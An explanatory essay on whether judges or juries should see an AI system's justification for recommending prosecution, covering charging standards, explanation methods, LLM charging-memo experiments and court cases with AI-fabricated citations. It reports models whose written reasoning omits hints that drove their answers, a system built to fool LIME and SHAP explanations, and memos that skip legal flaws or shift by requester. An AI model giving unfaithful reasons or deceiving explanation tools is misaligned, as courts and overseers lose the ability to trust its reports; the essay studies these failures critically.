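# Should the judge or jury at trial see an AI system's reasons for recommending prosecution?

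## How a charge reaches trial, and where the question comes from

In a criminal case, police investigate a complaint and gather evidence. A prosecutor then reviews it and makes the charging decision, which is whether to bring a case and for which offence. If the accused contests the charge, a fact-finder hears the evidence and gives a verdict. The fact-finder may be a jury, a judge sitting alone or, in countries such as Germany, a panel of professional and lay judges.

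Prosecutors now use artificial intelligence in the middle of this process, mostly to search and organise evidence. Similar software can also recommend whether a case should go ahead, with or without a score. It can attach a justification, such as a list of weighted factors or a memo like one a junior lawyer might write. The question is whether the people who later decide guilt should see that justification.

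### The steps and their tests

Many cases end before a prosecutor sees them. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) conducts most prosecutions in England and Wales. Its *Director's Guidance on Charging, seventh edition* (2026) lets police close an investigation on their own authority when the evidence is insufficient or a prosecution would not be in the public interest. Police may also ask a CPS lawyer for early advice, but they still make the decisions about the investigation. They charge some offences themselves and refer others to a prosecutor.

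The prosecutor then applies a test, which in the United States must be at least probable cause, roughly a reasonable ground for believing that this person committed this offence. Henderson (2019), in *Should Robots Prosecute and Defend?*, writes that little else binds an American prosecutor. The law forbids charges based on personal animus, on race or religion, or on the accused's exercise of a constitutional right, but courts defer heavily to prosecutors when reviewing such complaints, and they hardly review decisions to drop a case. The American Bar Association, the lawyers' professional body, has a higher standard, which Henderson classes as aspirational. It asks prosecutors to go forward only if they have enough admissible evidence to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and personally believe the accused is guilty.

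The English test is stricter than probable cause and has two parts. The Code for Crown Prosecutors, the CPS's rulebook for these decisions, first requires a realistic prospect of conviction, meaning that a reasonable court applying the law properly would be more likely than not to convict. The prosecutor then asks whether the public interest requires prosecution.

The standard is higher still at trial, where the fact-finder may convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. English judges usually tell juries that they must be sure of guilt. Most convictions in both countries follow a guilty plea, so most cases never reach this test. The question of what a fact-finder should see arises only in contested cases.

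The tests differ in kind as well as in how much proof they require. Probable cause can rest on material that the rules of evidence would keep from a jury. The evidential part of the English test, a realistic prospect of conviction, is a forecast of what a court will do. Suppose prosecutors bring a hundred cases, each with a 60 percent chance of conviction. All of them meet that part of the test, and about forty end in acquittal even if no prosecutor made a mistake. An AI system could therefore apply the charging test perfectly and recommend prosecution on grounds that fall well short of what a guilty verdict requires.

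A charge also reflects a choice among cases. Henderson quotes a 1940 speech in which Robert Jackson, then US Attorney General, told federal prosecutors that no office can investigate every complaint, so they must select the cases with the worst offences and the surest proof. Some reasons for a charging decision concern such priorities and have no bearing on what the accused did.

### Henderson's question and its companion

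In his introduction to a symposium on lawyers and AI, Henderson, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, imagined a machine at least as capable as a human being in every area of thought. He asked whether either side's lawyer in a criminal case would still have to be a person. He found no reason in principle to require a human defence lawyer. A defence lawyer serves one client's interests within the law, and a machine that did this better would be welcome. Prosecutors are harder to replace because part of their job is to judge. People expect them to decline many cases they could win, and almost nobody reviews those refusals. Henderson concluded that there is an inherent reason to keep human prosecutors, though he allowed that a machine's practical benefits might outweigh it.

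Henderson then sketched an arrangement in which a human and a machine both review every charge. In one version, a prosecution can proceed only if both approve it. The human keeps the power to decline, and the machine provides an early check on misguided cases, but it may also gain its own power to decline. In the other version, only the human's approval is required, so the machine's answer is advice. Henderson asked whether a prosecutor who goes ahead against that advice should have to publish written reasons, and whether those reasons should go to the judge or jury. He left both questions to future work.

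Henderson asked about a human prosecutor's reasons for overriding a machine that had advised against the case. The companion question is about a machine's reasons for recommending prosecution. A judge or jury who saw the reasons for an override would learn that a machine with access to the evidence had advised against the charge, which the accused might well want known. A machine's reasons for recommending prosecution would instead add support to the prosecution's side.

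| Human prosecutor | Machine | If both must say yes | If the human decides and the machine advises | Reasons a fact-finder might see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Can reach trial | Can reach trial | The machine's reasons for prosecuting |
| Yes | No | Stops | Can reach trial | The human's reasons for overriding the machine |
| No | Yes | Stops | Stops | None |
| No | No | Stops | Stops | None |

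Henderson's question comes up only when the prosecutor has the final say and brings a charge the system advised against. The companion question comes up whether the prosecutor or the system has the final say, and it will come up far more often if prosecutors usually agree with the system. One possible compromise is to disclose the system's advice only when it opposed the charge, so that only the accused could benefit. If the system recommends prosecution and the prosecutor declines, there is no trial. Henderson wondered whether the prosecutor should publish reasons in that case too, but those reasons would be for the public.

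Henderson calls the human-decides rule a form of logical "or". A true "or" would send a case to trial on the machine's recommendation even after a human had refused to prosecute, which he does not propose.

The grid leaves out two complications that matter for disclosure. A charging decision includes the choice of offence, so a system might support a charge of theft where the prosecutor brings one of robbery. The grid counts this as agreement, but the system's memo would help the defence. The two judgments may also not be independent. A prosecutor with a heavy caseload who reads the recommendation first may adopt it, and a judge or jury who then learned that the prosecutor and the system agreed would be counting one judgment twice.

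### Why the verdict stays human

Henderson's worry about prosecutors rests on an argument about juries that he made with Kiel Brennan-Marquez, another legal scholar, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). People often defend human decision-making on the ground that humans catch errors that machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expected this defence to weaken as machines improved, and wanted one that would hold even against a machine that judged better than any person. They based theirs on democratic equality, arguing that in a democracy those who judge should themselves be liable to be judged, a property they call role-reversibility. A juror can look at the accused and think that with worse luck the two of them might have changed places. A machine that will never stand trial has no such stake in the verdict, so on their account the legal system will be ready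 for robot jurors when it also has robot defendants. They do not say that juries arose for this reason, only that it explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons for keeping it.

Although a human judge or jury always has the chance to correct prosecutors, Henderson thought this requirement should cover the decision to prosecute as well as the verdict, because an arrest or a prosecution can ruin a life even when it ends in acquittal.

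Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends by other means. If so, the ideal applies to human judges but not to the machines that replace them. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, further support their view by arguing that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. The last claim is the easiest to doubt, because software can recommend leniency, and whether that counts as mercy depends on what one means by mercy.

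This dispute does not need to be resolved to answer the companion question, because the fact-finder remains human whatever the answer is. Role-reversibility does not settle how far a human verdict may rely on a machine's reasoning before the human part becomes a formality. Juries already hear machine output, such as breath test readings, and nobody thinks that the device has returned the verdict. A justification for prosecution is closer to a verdict than a breath test reading is, because it uses the evidence as a whole to support a conclusion about what should happen to the accused.

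### What prosecutors use AI for in 2026

Most current uses of AI in prosecutors' offices are far more limited than recommending charges. Sim Gill, the district attorney of Salt Lake County, Utah, gave the example of a 45-minute call at which five officers' body cameras record nearly four hours of video. KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence* reported in October that the office's software makes searchable transcripts and identifies moments that may matter, which lawyers then watch for themselves. The office also uses AI for legal research, within closed systems, and its managers have used it to practise awkward conversations with staff. Gill said that the office does not use AI to write court motions or make substantive legal decisions. Pacific Coast Business Times' *AI used cautiously by VC prosecutors, public defenders* (2026) describes careful use by both prosecutors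 and public defenders in Ventura County, California.

The CPS presents its own use of AI as a way to work more efficiently. In its AI mission statement, the CPS (2025) promises to use the technology ethically and to help staff work effectively, and its business plan for 2026–27 mentions experiments with AI to save hours of effort. The University of Oxford's *United Kingdom*, an atlas entry on AI in criminal justice as of September 2025, also notes commitments to human oversight and transparency. It describes a trial in which more than 400 CPS staff used Microsoft Copilot for tasks such as summarising emails, and it lists no CPS tool that recommends charges. The CPS's *Correspondence Drafting Tool*, an official record of a system with about 30 users, states that the tool's output plays no part in decisions.

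Drafting is the more troublesome of these uses. *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a California appeals court has appointed a judge to investigate errors in four cases. *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes an English prosecutor's written reasons that cited a nonexistent authority, which reportedly came from an AI answer to an internet search. Those reasons went to the child's lawyers, and High Court judges examined them when they reviewed the decision to prosecute. Giving them to the court that tries the child would be a different step.

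AI can also shape a charge before a prosecutor opens the file. The UK government's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* announced that police officers would use it to review and summarise evidence. A prosecutor who works from such a summary relies partly on the AI's assessment of the case, even without receiving a recommendation. However, Thorne (2026), in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, reports that forces in England and Wales have been told to suspend some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements.

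AI recommendations on whether to prosecute appear mainly in guidance that sets limits on them. *Artificial Intelligence in Public Prosecution* (Pizarro Zúñiga, 2026) contains guidelines written for the Justice Studies Center of the Americas, a regional body based in Santiago. The guidelines describe software that reads a police report or complaint, identifies the type of crime, predicts whether the case is viable, and suggests dismissal where, for instance, the time limit has run out or the facts disclose no crime. They say AI may never replace the prosecutor's decision to charge, and they classify any tool that guides a decision to dismiss or prosecute as high risk. *Hardwiring Justice* (Wallace, 2026) sets similar limits for American prosecutors' offices, where AI may flag inconsistencies in a case but may not determine charges or drive decisions to decline without human review.

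Under the guidelines for the Americas, a prosecutor's office should record the input data, the model version, the recommendation, the human review and the final decision for every relevant use of AI. Somebody could then ask to see that record at trial. Wallace expects prosecutors to be ready to explain an AI system's influence on charging to supervisors, to courts and, where the law requires it, to the defence, but does not include juries.

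The closest example in practice is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, in the north of England, used until 2021. According to the University of Oxford atlas, it combined many decision trees using 34 variables, including age, arrest history and postcode, to classify people under arrest as at low, medium or high risk of offending in the next two years. Those at low or medium risk could enter a rehabilitation programme and avoid prosecution if they completed it. The score therefore helped to decide who might face a charge. But it predicted future conduct and did not assess the evidence for the current offence, so it would have been a poor guide to guilt.

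No court is known to have shown a fact-finder an AI system's recommendation to prosecute. The surveys and guidance described above record no examples, but this is only modest evidence because a trial judge's ruling on such a document might never be published.

### Anchoring and automation bias

Much of the disagreement about disclosure concerns two habits of judgment. One is anchoring, in which a figure or conclusion seen early influences a later judgment, even when it should carry no weight. A juror who hears before the first witness that a system rated the case at 87 out of 100 may start from that number instead of the presumption of innocence, and adjust it too little as the evidence comes in. A prosecutor's opinion could have the same effect.

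Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough, or to miss what the machine did not flag. A prosecutor might accept a recommendation after a glance at the file, or watch only the body-camera clips that the software picked out and miss the moment that supports the accused's story. Pizarro Zúñiga calls for continuing training to prevent this bias, but doubts that human review can do much in overloaded offices that lack the means to examine how a tool reached its result. A juror would have less to check a recommendation against than a prosecutor does, since jurors see only the evidence the parties present.

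## What an AI justification for prosecution contains, and whether it can be trusted

A judge or juror's ability to check an AI system's reasons depends on the form those reasons take. The system might supply a list of factors with their weights, a score explained by separate software, or a memo in ordinary prose. An invented case helps to compare them. A guard stops a woman outside a pharmacy with $46 of unpaid cosmetics in her coat. Camera footage shows her putting them there, but no camera covers the tills. She has a receipt for shampoo from the same visit, and she tells the guard that a phone call distracted her and she forgot to pay for the rest. Police arrested her for shoplifting three years ago, but the case went no further. Theft requires an intention to steal, so the main question at trial would be whether she forgot.

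### A score with readable weights

The most transparent system is a sum. Developers collect past cases whose outcomes they know and use a statistical procedure to find the weight for each factor that best fits those outcomes. In logistic regression, a common method, the computer adds up the weights that apply to a new case and converts the total, z, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose a prosecutor's office has a model that forecasts the chance of conviction and recommends prosecution at 70 percent or above. Its printout for the woman at the pharmacy might look like this:

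| Factor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Starting value for every case | −0.5 |
| Had unpaid goods outside the shop | +1.2 |
| Footage of the goods going into a pocket or bag | +1.0 |
| Earlier arrest for the same offence | +0.6 |
| Goods worth less than $50 | −0.7 |
| Paid for other goods on the same visit | −0.4 |
| Total | +1.2 |

A total of 1.2 gives a 77 percent chance of conviction, so the system recommends prosecution. A reader can cross out the earlier arrest, which led nowhere, and redo the sum. The total falls to 0.6 and the chance to 65 percent, which is below the threshold, so the system would not have recommended prosecution without that arrest.

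This justification is faithful because the reader sees the same sum that produced the score, and some scholars want criminal courts to accept only readable models for that reason. But a faithful list can still be a poor guide to the case. The weights show which facts accompanied past convictions without showing why. Courts may convict people with earlier arrests more often because such people plead guilty more readily, which has no bearing on whether this woman forgot. The model also has no factor for her own account, which is the only matter in dispute.

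The outcome the developers chose to predict also matters. In *Algorithms As Prosecutors*, Chen, Ash and colleagues used all cases at the New Orleans District Attorney's office from 1988 to 1999 to build a model that predicts rearrest from characteristics of the defendant and the offence. Cases went to prosecutors at random, and some prosecutors charged more often than others, so the researchers could compare the model's choices with human ones. They estimated that at the same overall charging rate, the model would have cut rearrest by five to nine percentage points. Such a model could help an office decide where to spend limited time. But like the Durham police tool's score, its output would not show whether the woman at the pharmacy meant to steal.

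### An explanation added to a black-box score

Other systems involve too many steps for anyone to follow. A neural network, for instance, may multiply millions of numbers to reach one score. Developers then use a second program to explain the output.

One technique, feature attribution, divides the score among the inputs. A popular version uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. The program starts from the average score, adds the facts of the case one at a time and notes how far each moves the score, then averages the results over every possible order of the facts. If the average score is 52 and the pharmacy case scores 77, the program divides the 25-point difference among the facts. It might add 14 points for the recovered goods, 11 for the footage and 9 for the earlier arrest, then subtract 6 for the low value and 3 for the receipt.

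The alternative is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the advice. For the pharmacy case, it might read: "If the suspect had not been arrested before, the system would have advised against prosecution."

Attributions and counterfactuals both look much like the printout from the readable model, but neither is the calculation that produced the score. Attribution numbers depend on the developer's choices, such as whether "average" means all cases or only shoplifting cases. The program may also test the model on combinations that hardly ever occur, such as footage of concealment in a case with no goods. When two inputs rise and fall together, as postcode and arrest record often do, the program may attribute one input's influence to the other. A counterfactual can be true but selective. The advice might also have changed if there had been no footage, so whoever picks the counterfactual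 decides whether the reader learns about the woman's record or about the evidence.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows how far an explanation can differ from what a model actually does. LIME and SHAP are widely used attribution programs that work by feeding a model altered copies of real cases. The researchers built a system that could tell the real cases from the copies. It classified real defendants by race alone and the copies by an irrelevant factor, and the explanations usually ranked the irrelevant factor first. An honest developer would not build such a system, but a reader could not have detected the deception from the explanations alone.

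### A memo from a language model

A large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, generates text piece by piece from patterns in the writing on which its developers trained it. A prosecutor can paste in a police report and ask for a memo and a score. Companies already sell this: Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, describe a product called ProsecutionAI, whose maker advertises first drafts of charges and promises to turn a day of work into an hour. A memo on the pharmacy case might read:

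> The evidence supports a charge of theft. Footage shows the suspect hiding merchandise and walking past the tills without paying. Her claim that she was distracted is inconsistent with deliberate concealment. A previous arrest for the same conduct indicates a pattern, and prosecution would help deter theft. Recommendation score: 78.

Unlike the scores, the memo addresses the woman's explanation, and a reader can check each sentence against the file. Several sentences fail that check, because no camera covers the tills, "deliberate" assumes what the prosecution has to prove, and one arrest that did not lead to a conviction is not a pattern.

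A reader who corrected all this would still not know what produced the recommendation. The model generated the 78 as text, just as it generated the sentences before it, and no formula connects the score to the reasons. With the readable model, anyone could cross out the earlier arrest and redo the sum. With this one, the only way to find out how much the arrest affected the score is to delete it from the police report and run the model again, preferably many times, because the same request can produce a different memo and score on each run.

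### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers measure faithfulness in much the same way, by changing something in the question and checking whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the change. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a long, careful-looking explanation is not a sign of faithfulness.

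Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found far less of the problem when they tested models without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, they asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. If a model answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, something other than the arguments is producing the answers. The researchers found this pattern in 13 percent of pairs for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The same model can therefore look almost perfectly faithful in one test and mostly unfaithful in another.

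Charging resembles the hint experiment more closely. A case file contains many hints about the answer, starting with the arrest. A detective's covering note might describe the woman at the pharmacy as a regular offender. If the note influenced the recommendation, the hint results give some reason to doubt that the memo would mention it. But the models were answering quiz questions and date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are not error rates for charging memos today.

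### Twenty police reports and 140,000 memos

Pulvino and colleagues tested charging memos directly. They randomly selected 20 police reports from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City, all involving an arrest for a low-level offence such as shoplifting or drug possession. For each report, they wrote an altered version with a legal flaw. Eight of the flaws were minor, such as small inconsistencies or procedural slips. Four were moderate, casting doubt on whether some evidence was reliable or admissible. The other eight were severe enough to undermine the case, for instance because police had the wrong person or no lawful ground for a search. They also varied the suspect's name and stated race, with 15 Black men and 15 White men for each report.

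They submitted every version 30 times under each of four prompts, producing more than 140,000 memos. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer each supplied a short and a long prompt. The prosecutor's short prompt asked for a memo recommending charge or dismissal. The long one asked for an analysis of law and facts, the charging options and the case for diversion, a programme that replaces prosecution. Each memo came with a score, and a score above 50 on the long prompt's 100-point scale meant filing charges. The defence prompts asked what the prosecutor was likely to do.

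The researchers expected racial bias and found almost none, since the suspect's race moved the average score by less than half a point. What they found was a steady lean towards prosecution. The coefficients of their main regression imply roughly these average scores out of 100:

| Prompt | No flaw | Minor flaw | Moderate flaw | Severe flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor, long | 80 | 76 | 74 | 49 |
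| Defence, long | 74 | 70 | 68 | 39 |
| Prosecutor, short | 88 | 85 | 85 | 60 |
| Defence, short | 85 | 83 | 83 | 70 |

Minor and moderate flaws lowered a case's score by about six points at most. The average score fell below 50 only when a long prompt was used on a severely flawed case, and for the prosecutor it fell only just below. With short prompts, which Pulvino and colleagues expect less technically experienced lawyers to use, even severely flawed cases scored 60 or more.

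The score also depended on who asked for it. Under the long prompts, an identical report with no flaw scored almost seven points higher when the request came from a prosecutor than when it came from a defence lawyer, a bigger difference than a moderate legal flaw made. A reader could not detect this effect from a memo containing only facts about the suspect and the offence.

Some memos mentioned a problem with the case and recommended prosecution anyway. One memo, written for a defence lawyer in a drug case, noted that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine but still predicted a prosecution. Other memos left the problem out. A shoplifting report recorded that the suspects had paid for the items, but the memo cited their failure to pay. In another case, officers had stopped someone only for handing out flyers on a public pavement, then found a gram or two of crack cocaine. The memo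 cited the seriousness of the offence and the public interest in prosecuting drug crime, but did not mention the search, which was probably unlawful.

Scores tended to be lower the more often memos mentioned legal problems, which Pulvino and colleagues take as evidence that the scores were coherent and not random. But with the long prompts, scores often fell little when memos raised legal issues, unless the flaw was severe. Among all the memos that the researchers counted as noting a legal issue, the average score was about 45, and 36 percent still recommended prosecution.

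That last figure is rough because the researchers identified legal issues by searching for a short list of words that included "footage", "accused" and "weak". A memo that mentioned clear footage of a theft would count as noting a legal issue, while one that mentioned an "unlawful search" might not.

The defence prompts asked for a forecast, so a high score on them may be a fair prediction of what prosecutors do rather than a sign that the model leans towards prosecution. No prosecutors scored the same reports, so it is unknown how far the model's lean exceeds theirs. Pulvino and colleagues point out, however, that the theft of $13 of goods received an average score of 70.9, although many American prosecutors' offices now divert or decline such cases.

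The biggest limitation is the model's age. All the memos came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which reasons far less well than current models. Pulvino and colleagues reply that newer models will have their own biases. They add that a model able to spot a subtle legal flaw may also infer race from a name, so one bias could shrink as another grows. Their experiment could not test this prediction.

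### Newer models and the cases prosecutors drop

*The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models from early 2026 on 4,630 real decisions by Chinese prosecutors, covering 190 charges. LJP is legal judgment prediction, the usual test in this field, where a model predicts what a court decided. In China fewer than one public prosecution in a thousand ends in acquittal, so a test built from court cases can hardly measure whether a model recognises a case that should be dropped. In the new test, the models read the facts and chose between prosecution and three grounds for dropping the case: the evidence is insufficient, the conduct is not a crime or carries no liability, or the person is guilty but the prosecutor may waive punishment.

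Lu and colleagues report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. An F1 score for dropped cases, for example, combines the share of a model's "drop" answers that were right with the share of dropped cases it identified. When the only choice was to prosecute or drop a case, seven models averaged 0.90 for the cases prosecutors pursued and 0.48 for those they dropped. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on dropped cases, at 0.65, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.54 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.47.

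Part of this gap, which looks like the same lean towards prosecution, arises because pursued cases far outnumber dropped ones in this test. Suppose prosecutors pursue 90 cases out of 100 and drop 10, and a model gets one in ten of each group wrong. It correctly recommends dropping nine of the ten dropped cases but also recommends dropping nine of the pursued ones, so half of its "drop" answers are wrong. Its F1 score is 0.94 for pursued cases and 0.64 for dropped ones, even though its error rate is the same for both. The results show that these models were unreliable at identifying the cases to drop, which matters a good deal to the people in those cases, but they do not establish a bias towards prosecution. However, Lu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which legal models returned guilty verdicts in the great majority of invented cases about innocent people.

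The models did better on cases with weak evidence than on cases that required judgments about law or discretion. Gemini scored 0.83 on cases that prosecutors dropped for insufficient evidence. No model scored above 0.61 where the conduct carried no liability, or above 0.58 where prosecutors used their discretion. In the pharmacy case, a prosecutor could use that discretion to charge or to drop the case, given the small sum and the receipt.

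Lu and colleagues then tried the standard remedies. When they let GPT-5.4 reason for longer, its score rose from 0.54 to 0.77 on cases without liability but fell from 0.45 to 0.39 on discretionary cases. One model specialised for law did much worse than the general model it was built from. Further training that rewarded correct answers either pushed a model towards whichever outcome its training cases favoured or taught it little.

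The test takes its facts from prosecutors' published decisions, after legal experts removed phrases that gave away the answer. These facts are tidier than the raw police file behind a real charging decision. An answer counts as right if it matches what the Chinese prosecutor did. The scores measure only the choice of outcome, so a model could choose correctly and then give reasons that had nothing to do with its choice.

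### Errors that have reached the courts

The AI errors that courts have dealt with so far came from people using general-purpose tools to write legal text, not from systems built to recommend charges. *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, the English case of the nonexistent authority, comes closest to involving a charging justification. In October 2025, the CPS decided to charge a boy over something he allegedly did at age 11. His solicitors asked for a review, and on 21 April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue the prosecution and compiled a record of the decision that referred three times to a 2024 Court of Appeal judgment, *R v J*. According to Bot Mutiny, the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later, and the CPS disclosed the record on 7 October. The boy's lawyers then found that the judgment does not exist.

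The prosecutor said in a witness statement that the citation was an error and that she had meant *R v JTB*, a 2009 House of Lords decision. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal propositions in the record do not appear in that case either. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference. They found that the propositions were neither wrong in law nor contrary to CPS guidance. The court did not state how the citation got into the record. The link to AI comes from a report in the Guardian.

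Here the citations for the legal propositions were false, although the propositions themselves survived the court's scrutiny. Someone who checked only whether the conclusion was sound would have missed the error, which the opposing lawyers found. In a separate extradition appeal this year, the CPS accepted that generative AI may have been the immediate source of false authorities. According to the Law Gazette, it described the failure to verify them as the operative cause.

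In August 2025, Kyle Kjoller's lawyers petitioned for his release from detention in Nevada County, California. The District Attorney's response cited nonexistent cases and an irrelevant provision of the state constitution, according to *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*, an account by Kjoller's own lawyers at Civil Rights Corps. The appeals court twice refused to impose sanctions, the ABA Journal reports, though it ordered a new bail hearing. The California Supreme Court then sent the matter back and required the lower court to order the prosecutors to show why they should not be sanctioned, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy. An investigating judge was then appointed.

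In a sworn declaration reported by Johnson, a former prosecutor who oversaw three of the four affected cases alleges that a supervisor urged staff to use AI without any policy or training, and refused to let her report the mistakes immediately. She also says she still cannot tell for certain which errors came from her own drafting. Similarly, if a charging memo passed back and forth between a lawyer and a language model, even the lawyer might not know which reasons had come from the system.

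In *R v Gibson*, the problem was the instructions given to the AI. A police officer in England gave Microsoft Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked it for the most impactful personal statement possible, one that would put the offence in the higher harm category for sentencing. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) quotes the prompt, in which the officer said the goal was to secure the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The sentencing judge recognised the result as rhetoric and relied only on a few facts that the victim had actually recounted, such as the offender's balaclava. The Court of Appeal therefore found that the statement had not lengthened the 44-month sentence. It called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and said that nobody should ever rely on a statement prepared in this way in a criminal case.

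The statement drew on a real interview, so checking it against the transcript would have confirmed parts of it but would not have revealed that the officer had ordered a text to produce a particular sentence. A prosecutor could likewise ask a model for the strongest possible case for charging the woman at the pharmacy, and the reply could look just like a neutral assessment. A reader would need to see the prompt as well as the memo to tell the difference.

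## The case for withholding the justification

The mistakes in today's charging memos are a reason to keep them out of court, but that reason will weaken as the systems improve. The stronger case for withholding a memo applies even if it is accurate, and rests mostly on rules that courts already enforce against human prosecutors. The objection is only to showing the memo to the people who decide guilt, so the defence could still see it.

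### A charge is not evidence

American federal prosecutors bring most serious cases by indictment, a formal accusation approved by a grand jury. The Sixth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, publishes a model instruction telling trial jurors that the indictment is not evidence and "does not even raise any suspicion of guilt". *1.2 The Charge*, from the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, adds that an indictment does not prove anything.

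Judges give these instructions because jurors may hold an arrest or a charge against the accused. In *Taylor v. Kentucky* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a robbery trial in which the victim was the only prosecution witness and the accused was the only defence witness. The prosecutor read the indictment to the jury and remarked that the accused had the same presumption of innocence as every defendant now in prison. The trial judge refused to tell jurors about the presumption of innocence or to say that an indictment is not evidence. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the jury might have relied on the accused's status as a defendant. It did not decide whether refusing the instruction about the indictment would have been enough on its own to require reversal.

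A justification argues for believing the accusation that an indictment only states. If jurors need to be warned not to infer anything from the accusation, they need even more protection from a persuasive account of why the state made it. In the pharmacy case, the judge would tell jurors that the charge is not evidence and then give them a page explaining why it is right.

The best reply is that the rule controls how jurors use an indictment and does not stop them from seeing it. The comment to the Ninth Circuit's *6.2 Charge Against Defendant Not Evidence* lets judges give jurors a copy of the indictment during deliberations if the judge repeats the warning that it is not evidence. A judge could give jurors the AI system's justification with the same warning. But jurors need the indictment to know which offence they are judging, and they can judge it without the prosecutor's reasons.

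The rule also applies only to the decision to charge, which it gives no weight. The facts behind that decision may still be excellent evidence, and other rules determine whether a jury may learn them from a memo.

### Vouching by a machine

A prosecutor may argue that the evidence proves guilt but may not give a personal assurance of it, which lawyers call vouching. The best-known statement of the rule is in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Young* (1985). Billy Young, an oil company executive, had sold fuel oil to a refinery as more valuable crude. His lawyer told the jury that nobody in the courtroom, including the people at the prosecution's table, thought Young had intended to defraud the refinery. The prosecutor replied that he had been sitting at that table and thought Young had intended to. The Supreme Court held that the reply was improper, but not harmful enough to overturn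 the conviction given that the defence had not objected at the time.

The Court saw two dangers in such remarks. They can suggest that the prosecutor knows of further evidence that the jury has not heard. They also carry the government's authority, so jurors may trust its judgment over their own.

A score of 78 carries both dangers of vouching, even though the vouching rule was made for lawyers and a machine has no personal belief to express. Jurors would know that the system had processed the police file and could reasonably suppose that the file contained things they had not heard. The score would also come from a tool that the prosecutor's office had chosen. Jurors know that a prosecutor is taking a side, but they may think of software as neutral. In the experiment by Pulvino and colleagues, the score depended partly on whether a prosecutor or a defence lawyer had asked for it.

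The best reply comes from *Young* itself, where the Court found little harm partly because the prosecutor had tied his opinion to evidence the jury had heard, such as Young's testimony that his company received 85 cents a barrel. The professional standards quoted in the judgment allow a prosecutor to argue any reasonable inference from the evidence at trial. A memo that left out the score and the recommendation and discussed only that evidence would resemble a closing speech.

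This reply is a good argument for showing jurors the reasons, but not the score. The prosecutor's statement of belief in *Young* was still an error, even though overwhelming evidence supported it. And a memo reduced to a closing speech might tell jurors nothing the lawyers had not already told them.

### A witness nobody can cross-examine

The hearsay rule generally excludes a statement made outside court when someone offers it as proof of what it asserts. Witnesses in court take an oath and answer the other side's questions while the jury watches. Without those checks, jurors may not notice that a speaker was lying, unclear, forgetful or mistaken.

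The hearsay rule clearly covers part of a charging memo. If the memo repeats the guard's account from the police report, the statement is still the guard's. The system's own conclusions are harder to classify. *Machine Testimony* (Andrea Roth, 2017) describes the case of a man accused of re-entering the United States illegally, who said that officers had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. An officer had typed GPS coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a marker on the American side. The appeals court agreed that a marker placed by a person would have been classic hearsay, but held that the rule does not apply to a machine's assertion.

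Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, agrees that such output is not hearsay. She also rejects the idea that the programmer is the real speaker, since someone who writes software has not witnessed the events it reports. But jurors must still decide whether to believe the output, which she says can mislead them if it is false by design, unclear, or wrong in its analysis.

A single charging memo could come from a prompt that asked for a one-sided case, give a score with no definite meaning, and make a claim about the tills that no footage supports.

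British law addresses one source of these errors. According to *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* (2024), a later chapter by Roth, a British criminal court cannot admit a machine's statement whose accuracy depends on information from a person unless that information is proved accurate. To use the pharmacy memo, the prosecution would have to prove that the police report was accurate, probably by calling the guard. The jury would then hear from the guard directly and need the memo less.

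American defendants also have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. It was aimed partly at an English practice in which justices of the peace took sworn statements in private and the Crown used them at trial in place of the witnesses. Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the right has covered "testimonial" hearsay, which roughly means formal statements made to establish facts for a prosecution. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), which Roth discusses in *Beyond Cross-Examination*, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use a chemist's affidavit certifying a machine's result unless the chemist came to court.

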